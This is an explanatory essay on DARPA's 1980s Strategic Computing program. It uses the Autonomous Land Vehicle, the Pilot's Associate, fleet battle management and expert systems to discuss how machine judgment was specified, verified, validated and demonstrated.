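# What 1980s military autonomy programs reveal about specifying and verifying machine judgment

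## The 1980s programs and the meaning of specification, verification and validation

From 1983 to 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, funded and ran Strategic Computing, a program to create machines that could see, understand speech, reason and plan. DARPA promised three machines to show the program's worth: a driverless scouting vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and planning software for naval commanders. Each would need machine judgment, meaning a machine's choice among actions in a situation for which nobody had written a complete rule. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, conclude that the program had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised.

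### DARPA and the plan of October 1983

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. DARPA's program managers pick a technical problem and pay universities and companies to work on it, usually until someone has shown that the idea can work. A military service or a manufacturer then has to turn it into something usable. DARPA still describes its method in much the same way. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion.

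DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the plan that opened the program, is dated October 28, 1983, and makes its military case with a story about a radar. In a then-recent conflict, a computer-controlled radar had to track every approaching aircraft, even when they dropped decoys. The opposing side had the same radar and found a way to beat it. Its aircraft came over the horizon in groups of four and then split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The remedy was logically simple, but the troops in the field had no way to program it into the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and have it flown to the radar sites, which took several days.

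DARPA concluded that the services needed computers that could adapt to enemy behavior no designer had foreseen. This was reasonable, but it gave the builders a problem that faster computers could not solve. Designers cannot write down the correct response to a situation they cannot foresee, so they cannot easily say in advance what would count as correct behavior by the machine.

Other motives had less to do with radars. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, believed that microchips, computer design and artificial intelligence were all ready to advance rapidly with funding. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation program, a national effort in supercomputers and artificial intelligence, in the fall of 1981, and the Reagan administration was sharply raising defense spending. Roland and Shiman report that Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, came to think the Japanese program posed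 no major threat but saw that it could help him argue for new money in Congress.

DARPA put the program's cost at about $600 million over the first five years. It budgeted $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, but did not set amounts for later years. It planned to spend only $48 million of that $295 million on the military applications, and most of the rest on research into chips, computer designs and software and on shared facilities for researchers. By 1993 the agency had spent about $1 billion on the program, on top of its ordinary computing research.

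The applications mattered more than their share of the money suggests, because DARPA expected them to "pull" the research forward. A vehicle that drives itself needs machine vision, machine vision needs faster computers, and faster computers need better chips, so the requirements of a demanding vehicle would determine what researchers at every level worked on next. Kahn had wanted a "push," in which DARPA developed the basic technology first and let the uses follow. He compared the research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, since nobody could have asked the explorers to describe beforehand what they would find. Cooper answered that Congress would not pay for a "technology base" without knowing what it would do for a commander in the field, and by when.

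Cooper's view prevailed, so each application had to serve two purposes. According to the plan, it had to bring a major gain in realistic combat and demand an "aggressive but feasible" level of performance from the new technology. It also had to provide a good test bed, meaning a vehicle, simulator or office set aside for trying out experimental systems. A machine that suited researchers was not necessarily one that soldiers wanted. Kahn's draft of May 1983 had proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had its own secret research in that field, so by October the proposal had become a land vehicle for the Army. The published plan left open the possibility of changing back to an underwater vehicle.

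### The three applications

The **Autonomous Land Vehicle** was meant to cross open country on its own and scout a distant position. It would plan a route from a digital map, use sensors to watch the ground ahead, steer around obstacles, check its position against landmarks, and report what it found on arrival. DARPA also mentioned resupply and weapons delivery as possible uses. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) lists the vehicle among the applications that DARPA hoped would focus its research and show its military customers the value of that research.

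The **Pilot's Associate** was a response to the complaint that modern cockpits gave pilots more data and switches than they could handle in combat. The software would take over routine chores, detect early signs of a malfunction, advise on tactics, and respond to spoken commands. It would also learn an individual pilot's habits, such as how that pilot liked the controls to respond after wing damage. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* calls the plan's account of the system quite vague, and DARPA first paid contractors to work out what it would consist of. They settled on five cooperating programs for mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the outside situation, tactics, and communication with the pilot.

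**Battle Management** was for the commander of a group of warships. The system would display the whole battle area and suggest the enemy's possible intentions in order of likelihood. It would then propose courses of action, simulate how each might turn out, and write the operation plan for the one the commander chose. In practice it became two projects, one aboard ship and one at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor. DARPA set numerical targets, such as speeds and numbers of rules, for many of these goals.

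A separate program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, grew out of President Ronald Reagan's speech of March 23, 1983, and aimed to defend against nuclear missiles. Computer scientists disagreed about whether anyone could write trustworthy software for it. Many people assumed that the two programs were closely connected.

### How an expert system works

All three applications depended on expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts, and the inference engine applies the rules to whatever information comes in. An invented example for an aircraft with two fuel tanks needs only three rules:

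1. If the left tank holds fuel and the sensor shows no fuel flowing out of it, then the left valve is stuck.
2. If the left valve is stuck, then the usable fuel is the fuel in the right tank.
3. If the usable fuel is less than the flight back to base requires, then warn the pilot.

Suppose that the left tank holds 900 kilograms of fuel, the right tank holds 1,100, and the flight home requires 1,400. The total of 2,000 kilograms exceeds the requirement, but the sensor shows no flow from the left tank. Rule 1 therefore applies, and the inference engine adds the fact that the left valve is stuck. That fact triggers rule 2, which sets the usable fuel at 1,100 kilograms. Since 1,100 is less than 1,400, rule 3 applies and the warning appears.

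The program can show the pilot the chain of rules behind the warning, and an engineer can add a fourth rule without rewriting the other three. DARPA expected this ease of change to solve problems like the one with the radar.

The program's weakness is that it can take into account only what somebody has written down. A broken sensor, like a stuck valve, shows no flow. A pilot who noticed that the level in the left tank was still falling would suspect the sensor, but the program will report a stuck valve every time because none of its rules mentions broken sensors.

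*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains why this took so long. Textbooks leave out much of what specialists find obvious, and specialists also leave things out when they describe their own work, so the builders had to watch them solve real cases. One of the most successful programs of the time checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and worked out how the parts fitted together. Its first prototype had about 750 rules in 1980. By 1986 the program had about 3,500, after more than 50 person-years of work, and it handled over 97 percent of the orders for one family of computers.

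That was a narrow task, and people soon discovered a wrong answer when a customer's machine lacked a part. Bobrow and colleagues warned against tasks that rest mainly on common sense, which they called a "tar pit". They also listed abilities that expert systems of the time could not reliably provide, including understanding English, handling complicated spatial models and understanding human intentions. DARPA's applications needed similar abilities. The vehicle had to interpret terrain, the naval system had to estimate what an enemy intended, and both the naval system and the cockpit assistant had to understand speech. However, the advice was for people who wanted a working product with the tools of 1986, and DARPA was paying for better tools. The advice shows how far the research had to go, but it does not prove that the goals were unachievable.

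### Four terms and a fuel warning

A *specification* is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to tell success from failure. For example, "Warn the pilot within one second when usable fuel falls below 1,400 kilograms" is a specification. "Help the pilot manage fuel" is too vague to be one, because two honest observers could watch the same flight and disagree about whether the system had done it. Roland and Shiman quote an Air Force scientist who recalled that the statement of work for the Pilot's Associate, the document setting out what contractors must deliver, became "almost philosophical" and lacked detailed requirements. The scientist thought this had helped, since the contractors could discover better objectives as they worked. But the lack of detailed requirements also left less to measure the result against.

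*Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that the system and its specification serve the real need in real conditions. In a review of the expert systems field, Lydiard found that writers often used the two words interchangeably and that each author tended to define them afresh. When a report from the period describes a system as "validated", readers therefore need to find out what its makers actually checked.

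*Capability* is what a system can do at its best, whatever its builders asked of it.

The fuel warning shows how a system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification requires a warning within one second whenever usable fuel falls below the amount needed to fly straight back to base. The engineers run 1,000 simulated flights, and the warning appears on time in every one, so verification succeeds. Then a pilot flies a mission on which a missile battery lies across the straight route home. That route takes 1,400 kilograms of fuel, but the way around the battery takes 1,700. The warning comes on just below 1,400, as the specification requires, when the pilot is already about 300 kilograms short of the fuel needed to get home safely.

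Validation would have caught this, for instance by having combat pilots use the system on realistic missions. More verification would not have helped, because the engineers drew their 1,000 flights from the specification, which did not mention missile batteries. Another 10,000 flights of the same kind would have gone just as well. The system did not necessarily lack capability. If the aircraft's computer already held a map of enemy defenses and could work out the longer route, it could have given the right warning, but the specification did not require it to.

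Specialists at the time disagreed about how much of this trouble was avoidable. The NASA paper *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems* blamed the way people developed these programs. It held that the ordinary definitions of verification and validation applied to expert systems, and that both were possible if developers documented their requirements properly. Bobrow and colleagues thought the main difficulty was getting the specification right. In their experience, nobody knew exactly what an expert system could do until someone had built a prototype, and they advised builders to expect to throw most of the prototype away. Even the order-checking program outgrew its original task. About 15 percent of the rules that Digital added later expanded the definition of the job to cover things like laying cables.

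The NASA position seems right for a fuel warning, since a careful engineer could have thought of the missile battery. It is harder to defend for a machine that DARPA wanted because it would handle situations nobody had thought of.

A machine built to exercise judgment can fall short for three reasons. It may have been unable to do the task. Its makers may have stated the task wrongly, or too vaguely for any result to settle whether the machine had succeeded. Or the tests may have left out the conditions in which the fault would appear. These causes can occur together, as they did with the fuel warning, where the omission in the specification carried over into the tests. A pilot who runs out of fuel sees the same failure whatever the cause, but a more powerful computer helps only if the machine was unable to do the task.

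## What the planning documents asked the machines to do

In its October 1983 plan, DARPA based its case for adaptive machines on a radar that lost four aircraft at once. The radar aimed at the midpoint of the group, which works while the aircraft fly close together because all of them are near it. If the four then turn north, east, south and west at 250 meters per second, their midpoint stays where it was, but after 20 seconds each aircraft is 5 kilometers away from it and the radar is pointing at empty sky.

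According to DARPA, the radar was supposed to recognize countermeasures, but its designers had not anticipated this one. A specification based on the story might have set a time within which troops should be able to correct the machine themselves, say one hour, and the share of unfamiliar tactics it should handle without correction. The plan's chapters contain neither figure. Adaptability was the military reason for the program, but DARPA set no target for it and wrote only that people could change a knowledge base "quickly".

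### The targets that had numbers

Many other things did have targets. DARPA described a scouting vehicle that would cover up to 50 kilometers cross-country and move at up to 60 kilometers per hour. Its navigation software would need about 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule firings a second. A rule "fires" when the program examines it and acts on it in a particular situation. Expert systems of the time had 2,000 rules on average and fired 50 to 100 a second, so the vehicle needed about three times as many rules and at least 70 times the speed. Its computers had to fit into 15 cubic feet, weigh less than 500 pounds and draw less than a kilowatt.

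The fleet system would need about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion a second to understand English. For the Pilot's Associate, DARPA estimated that just monitoring the aircraft's power, electrical and hydraulic systems could take several thousand rules. The software would have to process them perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed.

Speech recognition had the most carefully worded goals, each with a fiscal year:

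- 1986: words from a 100-word vocabulary, spoken by one known person in severe noise and under moderate stress.
- 1988: sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with a moderately restricted grammar, in low noise and under low stress, by a system that adapts to the speaker.
- 1989: connected speech from a 200-word vocabulary with a strict grammar, by any speaker, in severe noise and under high stress.
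- 1992: sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary with natural grammar, by any speaker, in moderate noise and under low stress.

The vocabulary shrinks in 1989 because DARPA was planning for two different settings. A fighter pilot needs few words but speaks in noise of up to 115 decibels, while a commander's staff needs thousands of words in a fairly quiet room. Conditions like these help make a goal testable, but the list gives no error rate. A system that misheard one word in five and one that misheard one in 200 could both count as meeting the 1992 goal. DARPA did require at least 95 percent accuracy from software that would sort written messages and retrieve information from them.

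The goals for machine vision were much vaguer. By 1986 the system had to recognize "simple terrain with crude objects", and by 1990 it had to cope with complex terrain and "rich object descriptions". Two engineers looking at the same field of scattered bushes could disagree about whether it was simple or complex.

DARPA also gave two different estimates of the computing power needed for the vehicle's vision. The description of the vehicle gives 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, enough to find roads, obstacles and landmarks at up to 60 kilometers per hour. Eleven pages later, the section on vision research gives 1 trillion operations a second to meet the project's "long-range objectives". Both could be right if the long-range vehicle had a harder task, but the tasks listed beside the smaller figure already include most of what DARPA wanted the vehicle to see. The trillion is also hard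 to reconcile with the millionfold improvement DARPA called for. DARPA put affordable machines of the day at below 100 million operations a second, and a trillion is only 10,000 times 100 million. A millionfold improvement would fit a starting speed of just one million operations a second.

The planners had little to extrapolate from. One university robot of the time stopped after every meter of corridor to look again, and each look took 15 minutes of computing. A vehicle at 60 kilometers per hour covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so the robot's program would have had to run 15,000 times faster to keep up, even in a corridor. Estimates made on this basis could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They were useful for deciding what kind of computer to build, but not for determining whether a vehicle saw well enough.

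### Judgment without a standard

A rule count measures a program's size, so a fleet system with 20,000 bad rules would have matched DARPA's estimate. Rule counts, firing rates and processor speeds were easily measured proxies for the quality DARPA actually wanted. DARPA partly conceded this when it noted that its rates in rules per second were "for comparison purposes only", because the rules written late in the program would be more complex than existing ones.

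The fleet system's main task was to judge the enemy's intentions and weigh possible responses against aims such as protecting the fleet, damaging the enemy and obeying the rules of engagement. DARPA's description of the system set no standard of correctness for these judgments. The Pilot's Associate had to offer advanced tactics to a pilot on the first day of combat, but DARPA did not define a good tactic. The vehicle had to identify targets on arrival and interpret what it saw, with no figure for how often it could be wrong.

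The technology charts in the plan's appendices have a similar slant. One of the later tasks on the language understanding chart is to build programs that can model cooperating and competing planners, which comes close to inferring what an enemy intends. The chart's final figure is a processing speed of 1 billion instructions a second.

The further a target was from the commander, the more exact it was. The quality of the machines' advice was described least exactly, though it was the reason for all the other targets. For memory chips in space, DARPA specified a speed of at least 200 megahertz, power of tens of milliwatts for a typical 16-kilobit memory, and survival of a radiation dose of 50 million rads. An engineer could test a chip against these targets on a bench.

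DARPA set these numbers because it wanted the applications to test the technology at a realistic scale, since a program that works in the laboratory can fail when it grows. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a Defense Science Board report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, gave an example of the difference in scale. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to answer, while a system on which lives depended might need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. Speed is part of good judgment in combat, because correct advice is useless after the missile has hit, but a fast enough machine could still give bad advice.

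The advisers approved of DARPA's three applications as test problems for the technology, but they disagreed about how soon such systems could arrive and about the combat value of autonomous vehicles. They warned that obtaining the rules might cost more than the hardware and everything else combined, since the builders would need a full working understanding of the human behavior they hoped to imitate. Faster chips would not reduce that cost, because it came from working out what good judgment consists of, which is also necessary for specifying judgment.

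DARPA proposed one test that could have measured judgment directly. Pilots would fly on instrumented combat ranges with and without the Pilot's Associate, and evaluators would compare their combat performance. The advantage of this design is that nobody has to define a good tactic beforehand. If pilots survive more often with the associate, something about it helps. But DARPA did not state how large the improvement had to be. Suppose pilots survive 70 of 100 mock fights without the associate and 74 with it. A supporter could call that a success, and a skeptic could answer that a gap that small easily arises by chance.

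A standard for reading enemy intentions was also possible. An evaluator could collect every case in which the fleet system gave an enemy move a 70 percent chance, and check whether the enemy made that move about seven times in ten. Weather forecasters already checked their work in much this way. Navies seldom fight, however, so most of the cases would have to come from exercises in which a navy's own officers play the enemy. DARPA could have written down more than it did, but for some kinds of judgment the evidence needed to check a number would have been scarce.

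### How the vehicle got its milestones

The vehicle's milestones, the dated performance targets that the program had to show it had met, came out of a negotiation. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager behind the vehicle, and Ronald Ohlander, who managed the agency's artificial intelligence research, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Roland and Shiman report that Kelly found the answers far too conservative. As he recalled, he "sort of added twenty percent" to their numbers. The researchers objected strenuously, and Kelly eventually accepted a compromise that he considered too easy and they still considered too difficult.

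Leighty and Lane (1985), in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, an Army paper, listed the yearly milestones as follows:

| Year | Distance and ground | Speed | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road on a preset route | Up to 10 km/h | Forward motion only, with no obstacles to avoid |
| 1986 | 5 km road course | Up to 20 km/h | Steer around fixed objects that are small relative to the road's width |
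| 1987 | 5 km of open desert | Up to 5 km/h | Plan the route and identify types of soil and ground cover |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network | Up to 20 km/h | Navigate by landmarks, update the map, leave the road to avoid obstacles |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles | Up to 10 km/h | Plan a new route when an obstacle is impassable |
| 1990 | 20 km of woodland and 50 km of paved and unpaved roads | Up to 50 km/h | Plan a route with several goals |

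These milestones are far more definite than "complex terrain", and an observer with a stopwatch could check most of them, but they still leave gaps. "Up to 10 kilometers per hour" sets only a maximum, so a vehicle that moved very slowly the whole way would meet it. The list does not specify the number of runs, the share that had to succeed, the weather or the light. One good run on a dry afternoon might meet a milestone even if the next nine failed, and such gaps mattered once DARPA began showing the vehicle in public. The last milestone also fell short of what the plan originally described, because the 50 kilometers were now on roads and the cross-country distance was 20.

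Kelly deliberately made the milestones demanding so that the pressure to meet them would drive the research. This is defensible, since people who set their own deadlines tend to leave themselves room, but it makes a milestone hard to use as evidence afterward. If the vehicle fell 20 percent short, no one could tell from the shortfall alone whether the machine was poor or the target was too high. The milestones also did not measure what a scout unit needed. None of them required the vehicle to find an enemy position and report it correctly, although DARPA had used this mission to explain the project.

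The builders also disagreed about what each part of the vehicle's software should do. Roland and Shiman describe a long argument over which tasks belonged to vision and which to planning. Advanced Decision Systems, a company that worked on the planning software, wanted that software to do nearly all the high-level interpretation and control the whole system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to divide the reasoning among several modules, with no single module controlling the rest. Roland and Shiman regard this argument as a healthy way to work out a new design, and it probably was. Until the builders settled it, though, they had no fixed standard for testing either part by itself. If the vehicle turned the wrong way, the vision and planning groups could each blame the other's software.

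### Who decided what was needed

The Army was interested in robot vehicles before DARPA's program began. In 1981 it commissioned a study that suggested 100 uses for artificial intelligence and robotics. By 1985, according to Leighty and Lane, the Army's users had "expressed a need" for autonomous vehicles, but its laboratories thought the technology immature. An engineer cannot work out from such a general need how far a vehicle must go or how often it may get lost. DARPA's project supplied such figures, but Leighty and Lane explain that it aimed to develop navigation technology, not a vehicle as such. The Army planned to use the results in a separate program to demonstrate robotic vehicles on missions of value to its soldiers.

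At Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor, the Navy set the requirements for the planning software. Roland and Shiman contrast this with DARPA guessing at what was needed. One of the five planned programs would monitor the fleet's readiness and help allocate its ships. Allocating ships was already part of the staff's job, so experienced officers could compare the program's proposals with their own. This gave the builders something close to validation from an early stage, though not a numerical definition of a good allocation.

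The Air Force, which managed most of the planning for the Pilot's Associate, chose to leave the goals open. After Perceptronics and other companies explored the concept for DARPA, the Air Force wrote its own description during 1985 and 1986 and studied whether the idea was feasible. The result was the "almost philosophical" statement of work.

The Air Force scientist who described the document that way also defended it. In the account Roland and Shiman quote, the scientist said the room for discovery made it creative instead of restrictive. The scientist admitted the risks were obvious but thought good management on both sides had made the rewards substantial.

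This argument is stronger than it may sound, because nobody had built such an assistant and a detailed specification written in 1985 would have committed the contractors to guesses. Bobrow and colleagues had found that builders learn what an expert system can do only by making a prototype. The Air Force also had other ways to guide the work. A task force of experienced flight crews and engineers directed the development, and flight crews can recognize useless advice without a document that defines useful advice. A board of leading researchers advised on technical questions, and the team used early prototypes as a baseline for improvement.

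The risk was that people who set their objectives during a project can always find objectives they have met. A baseline can show that this year's version is better than last year's, but not that either is good enough to fly with. Exploring for the first two years and then setting firm requirements would have kept most of the freedom and reduced this risk. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) still stated the purpose broadly. It described a network of cooperating expert systems that would enhance a pilot's "situational awareness", or grasp of what is happening around the aircraft. It also gave the project the aim of testing and guiding DARPA's speech, knowledge-based and parallel-processing technologies, but a project could test technologies well without making any pilot more aware.

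### The A-7 requirements document

Military software could have exact requirements. In *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems*, Kathryn Heninger (1980) explained how she and her colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory had written them for the flight program of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. The program read sensors and cockpit switches, calculated the aircraft's position, drove the pilot's displays and helped aim weapons. Heninger's team described only behavior observable from outside the program. They stated the value each output should have in every circumstance and left the programmers to decide how to produce it.

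One entry covers the magnetic heading, the compass direction in which the aircraft's nose points. In most of the program's operating modes the requirement is a single line: the computer must always send out the angle given by two particular sensor readings. A separate mode applies when the inertial measurement set, an instrument that senses the aircraft's motion, has failed. In that mode the correct output depends on the instrument's selector switch:

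1. If the switch is off, the computer must send out zero, which means north.
2. If the switch is in any other position, the computer must send out the angle from the sensor readings, as usual.

The switch is either off or not, so a reader can see that every situation has exactly one answer. A tester can simulate the failure, turn the switch and check the output without knowing the program's internal design. Heninger also wanted specifications to list "undesired events", such as failed devices and wrong inputs, and to state how the software should respond to each. Such a list would probably have exposed the flaw in a fuel-warning program that mistakes a broken sensor for a stuck valve.

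Her team had advantages that DARPA's contractors lacked. The A-7 program already existed, so they could find out what it did and ask the people who maintained it. An aircraft's heading also has one correct value. The document still ran to hundreds of pages. That would be a lot of work for a research prototype that its builders expect to throw away.

The method cannot specify machine judgment completely, almost by definition. A table with the right recommendation for every situation would be a complete rule, so the machine would only have to look up the answer and would not need judgment.

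However, a table can list many requirements that a judgment must meet. An author could not list the best route for the land vehicle across every landscape, but could require its route-planning program to propose only routes that stay within the vehicle's fuel supply and avoid slopes too steep for it. The program would also have to answer within, say, 60 seconds and report failure if it found no acceptable route. A similar entry for the fleet system could forbid any plan that broke the rules of engagement. These requirements exclude bad answers without specifying the best one, and a tester can check them on landscapes and battles the designers have never seen.

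Heninger's approach could have covered the limits on a judgment, the time allowed for it and the machine's behavior when something broke. To assess the machine's choice among acceptable answers, evaluators would still need to compare it with human experts or measure results, as in DARPA's proposed flights with and without the associate. DARPA's 1983 plan was only an overview for starting a research program, and the agency expected to revise it as the technology developed. Such requirements belonged in the contracts and test plans that followed. For the Pilot's Associate, the Air Force deliberately left detailed requirements out of the statement of work.

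Plans and contracts are good evidence of what people intended, and a series of them can show when intentions changed. Roland and Shiman found that the speech researchers kept the goal of 10,000 words throughout the program and had systems that met it running by the end. For vision, a plan drafted in 1987 dropped the goals of reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1993 and three-dimensional vision at a trillion instructions a second. These documents are much weaker evidence of what people did. The 1983 plan proves that DARPA meant to compare pilots with and without the Pilot's Associate, but not that anyone flew the comparison. A loose statement of work does not prove loose testing either, because the flight crews who guided the Associate may have held it to strict standards that nobody wrote into the contract.

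## Public demonstrations of the Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA set out in planning documents what the Autonomous Land Vehicle should do, and between May 1985 and November 1987 officials and reporters could watch it operate. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver, won the contract to build it in August 1984. Its engineers put a fiberglass shell on an eight-wheeled chassis, filled it with computers and mounted a color camera at the front. The vehicle was about 10 feet high, weighed eight tons and turned like a tank, by stopping the wheels on one side. Leighty and Lane mention a dead-man switch to stop it if it went out of control.

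DARPA had planned the first demonstration for November 1985, but late in 1984 it added an earlier one for May 1985. This left Martin Marietta about nine months, so the company bought most of the parts off the shelf.

### From camera image to steering

The company's engineers explained how the first version worked in a paper by Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*. The vehicle repeated six steps as it drove:

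1. **Separate road from surroundings.** The software combined the camera's red, green and blue images so that the pavement stood out from the dirt beside it. It then blurred the result to hide pebbles and marked every point as road or not road, depending on whether its value passed a threshold.
2. **Trace the edges.** The software followed the border between the two regions and listed points along it.
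3. **Place the edges on the ground.** For the nearest 15 to 20 feet, the software assumed that the road was as flat as the ground under the wheels. Beyond that, it assumed that the two edges ran parallel and used the way they converged in the image to calculate whether the road rose or fell. The result was a road model, a list of points along the center of the road with their distances from the vehicle.
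4. **Check the model.** A pothole at the roadside could make an edge so jagged that the calculated road folded back over the vehicle's roof. The software threw out such models, and also those that disagreed badly with the previous path.
5. **Draw a path.** The software fitted a smooth curve through the points and cut it into 25-centimeter pieces.
6. **Steer.** Every 40 milliseconds, a separate program compared the vehicle's position, heading and speed with the path and corrected them.

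Producing a road model took about 2.4 seconds, or 60 steering cycles, so the vehicle was always following a path calculated from an old picture. Lowrie and colleagues worked out how old the picture could be. They wanted the vehicle to stay within half a meter of the center of the road. They expected a steering error of 0.3 meters to begin with, plus 2 centimeters for every meter of path, so a path was good for 10 meters:

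0.3 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.5 meters

The vehicle had to take and process one picture, then process the next, before it reached the end of the first path. At 5 kilometers per hour, it covers 10 meters in 7.2 seconds, which leaves 3.6 seconds per picture. At 20 kilometers per hour, the same limits would leave only 0.9 seconds.

The vehicle used a stored map when its vision failed. Surveyors had measured the centerline of the test track to within 15 centimeters. If the camera software could not find the road, or the vehicle strayed more than half a meter from the center, a program took points from the map and passed them in the same form as a road model to the steering program, which followed them as usual.

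The map alone could not have guided the vehicle the whole way. The vehicle estimated its position from a gyroscope and sensors that measured how far it had rolled, and the engineers expected this estimate to drift by 2 meters over a kilometer. The track was about 6 meters wide and the vehicle 3, leaving only 1.5 meters on each side. To prevent the drift from taking the vehicle off the road, the software kept matching the map to the road the camera detected.

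### The demonstrations of 1985, 1986 and 1987

For the May 1985 run, DARPA allowed the vehicle to drive blind for up to 25 percent of the distance. It covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, 870 meters of that under visual control:

- Average speed: 1,016 ÷ 1,060 = 0.96 meters per second, or about 3.5 kilometers per hour.
- Share driven by vision: 870 ÷ 1,016 = 86 percent.

Lockheed Martin, the successor to Martin Marietta, recounts that the vehicle stopped in front of 80 military and academic officials. It had comfortably exceeded the 75 percent requirement for vision. Lowrie and colleagues listed a required speed of 5 kilometers per hour, and the vehicle's average was lower, but they still called the demonstration a success. Leighty and Lane gave the speed of the run as 5 kilometers per hour, which matches the requirement rather than the average.

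The vehicle switched to its stored map 18 times, mostly for less than a meter. If these 18 stretches account for all 146 meters driven without vision, a few must have been much longer.

DARPA claimed that the vehicle had driven 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. That may be a fair comparison with robots that analyzed whole scenes, such as those that stopped every meter to compute, but the National Academies mention a 1977 Japanese vehicle that used special hardware to follow white lines at up to 30 kilometers per hour. The run also required little machine judgment. The software mainly had to decide whether to rely on the latest picture, and Lowrie and colleagues wrote that neither this demonstration nor the next needed a major breakthrough.

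The November 1985 demonstration was harder because DARPA no longer allowed the map to override vision. The vehicle had to drive a straight stretch at 10 kilometers per hour, take a sharp curve at 3, stop at a T-junction, turn around on the spot and drive back along the course. Engineers had added a laser scanner that measured distances to the surface ahead. The vehicle passed but often behaved erratically, which the engineers blamed on the complexity of running at least 25,000 lines of code on ten processors.

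In June 1986 the vehicle drove 4.5 kilometers at up to 10 kilometers per hour, including a near-hairpin turn. The run went so well that Kelly, the DARPA manager, held another demonstration for the press a few weeks later. In October the vehicle steered around obstacles while staying on the road, and it reached 20 kilometers per hour on a stretch without obstacles. The 1986 milestone listed both abilities together, but demonstrating them separately did not show that the vehicle could spot an obstacle in time at full speed.

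In the summer of 1987, a team from Hughes, another aerospace company, tested its planning software on the vehicle. For the first time, an autonomous vehicle crossed open country on a route it had planned from a digital map and sensor data, avoiding gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes. According to the National Academies, the vehicle completed about 75 percent of its runs over roughly a year of such trials, at 3.5 to 5 kilometers per hour. A person driving a pickup truck covered the same course at 10 kilometers per hour.

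The 75 percent figure is more informative than a pass because it includes the failures, but it applies only to selected terrain. The vehicle could not reliably detect anything less than 2 to 3 feet high, so the organizers chose routes without smaller obstacles that could endanger it. A scout vehicle in unknown terrain could encounter such obstacles.

The formal demonstration in November 1987 took place on a road. The vehicle averaged 14 kilometers per hour, 4 more than required, and reached 20. It also steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers per hour. The demonstration was closer to the milestone the Army had listed for 1986 than to the one for 1987, which called for open desert.

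### What engineers saw between demonstrations

On ordinary days the vehicle was much less dependable. Its vision performance varied from month to month, and sometimes from test to test. In *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*, Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues explained why color was an unreliable guide. Their most dependable method, used in all formal demonstrations up to 1986, subtracted the blue image from the red one. Pavement looked bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so the subtraction made the boundary clear.

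Identifying the road by color worked while the pavement was clean and evenly lit. Dirt tracked in by heavy vehicles gave part of the road the color of the shoulder. Fresh asphalt patches differed in color from the old surface, and shaded ground beside the road could look like pavement. In the fall, low sun glittering on polished pebbles in the tarmac also caused errors in the software.

To adapt to changing light, the software sampled the road's color in each new image. The first version always sampled the same places in the image, so on a curve it could sample grass instead of road. Turk and colleagues corrected this by predicting where the road would appear. They also developed a method for handling shadows, but by the time of their paper they had tested it but not yet used it to drive the vehicle.

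Calculating the road's shape caused trouble too. The engineers and their partners at the University of Maryland went through four methods:

| Method | How it placed the road in space | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point | Used the point where the two edges would meet in the image | Worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes produced a road that folded back on itself |
| Flat earth | Treated the road as a flat surface | Was fast, but went wrong on hills and when the vehicle's body rocked |
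| Hill and dale | Raised or lowered the calculated road to keep its width constant | Handled straight hills better, but failed in curves |
| Zero bank | Added further assumptions to cope with curves | Ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers |

Each method relied on an assumption about roads and failed where that assumption was false. A demonstration could reveal this only if the course included such a road. Small mechanical changes could also have unexpected effects. In early 1986 the engineers installed a device that turned the camera to follow curves, and the vehicle began to swing from side to side until it drove off the road.

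Passing a demonstration proves that the parts worked together and that the vehicle could do the task at least once, on that road and in that light. This is valuable evidence for a new kind of machine, because a method that works in a laboratory can easily fail outside it, as the vanishing-point method did. The June 1986 pass was probably not luck, since the engineers had run more than 400 tests in the previous two months, including 60 runs over the whole track.

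Passing the demonstration did not show how often the vehicle would fail. A count of the successes in those 60 practice runs would have given DARPA a better idea of its reliability, but only on one track that the engineers knew well. The National Academies note that people had to tune the first road-finding method by hand for different roads and conditions. Part of the judgment that visitors saw therefore came from the engineers who had adjusted the software beforehand.

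### How the milestones shaped the work

Speed was easy to measure and easy for visitors to appreciate, but it was a poor measure of how well the vehicle could see. A method that made fewer mistakes but took twice as long to process each picture could make the vehicle miss its speed target. Turk and colleagues chose the flat-earth method because it was much faster and worked well enough on the roads and at the speeds of the 1986 demonstrations. An observer from the BDM Corporation, which hosted many of the project's meetings, worried that the schedule was encouraging the company building the vehicle to cut corners in this way.

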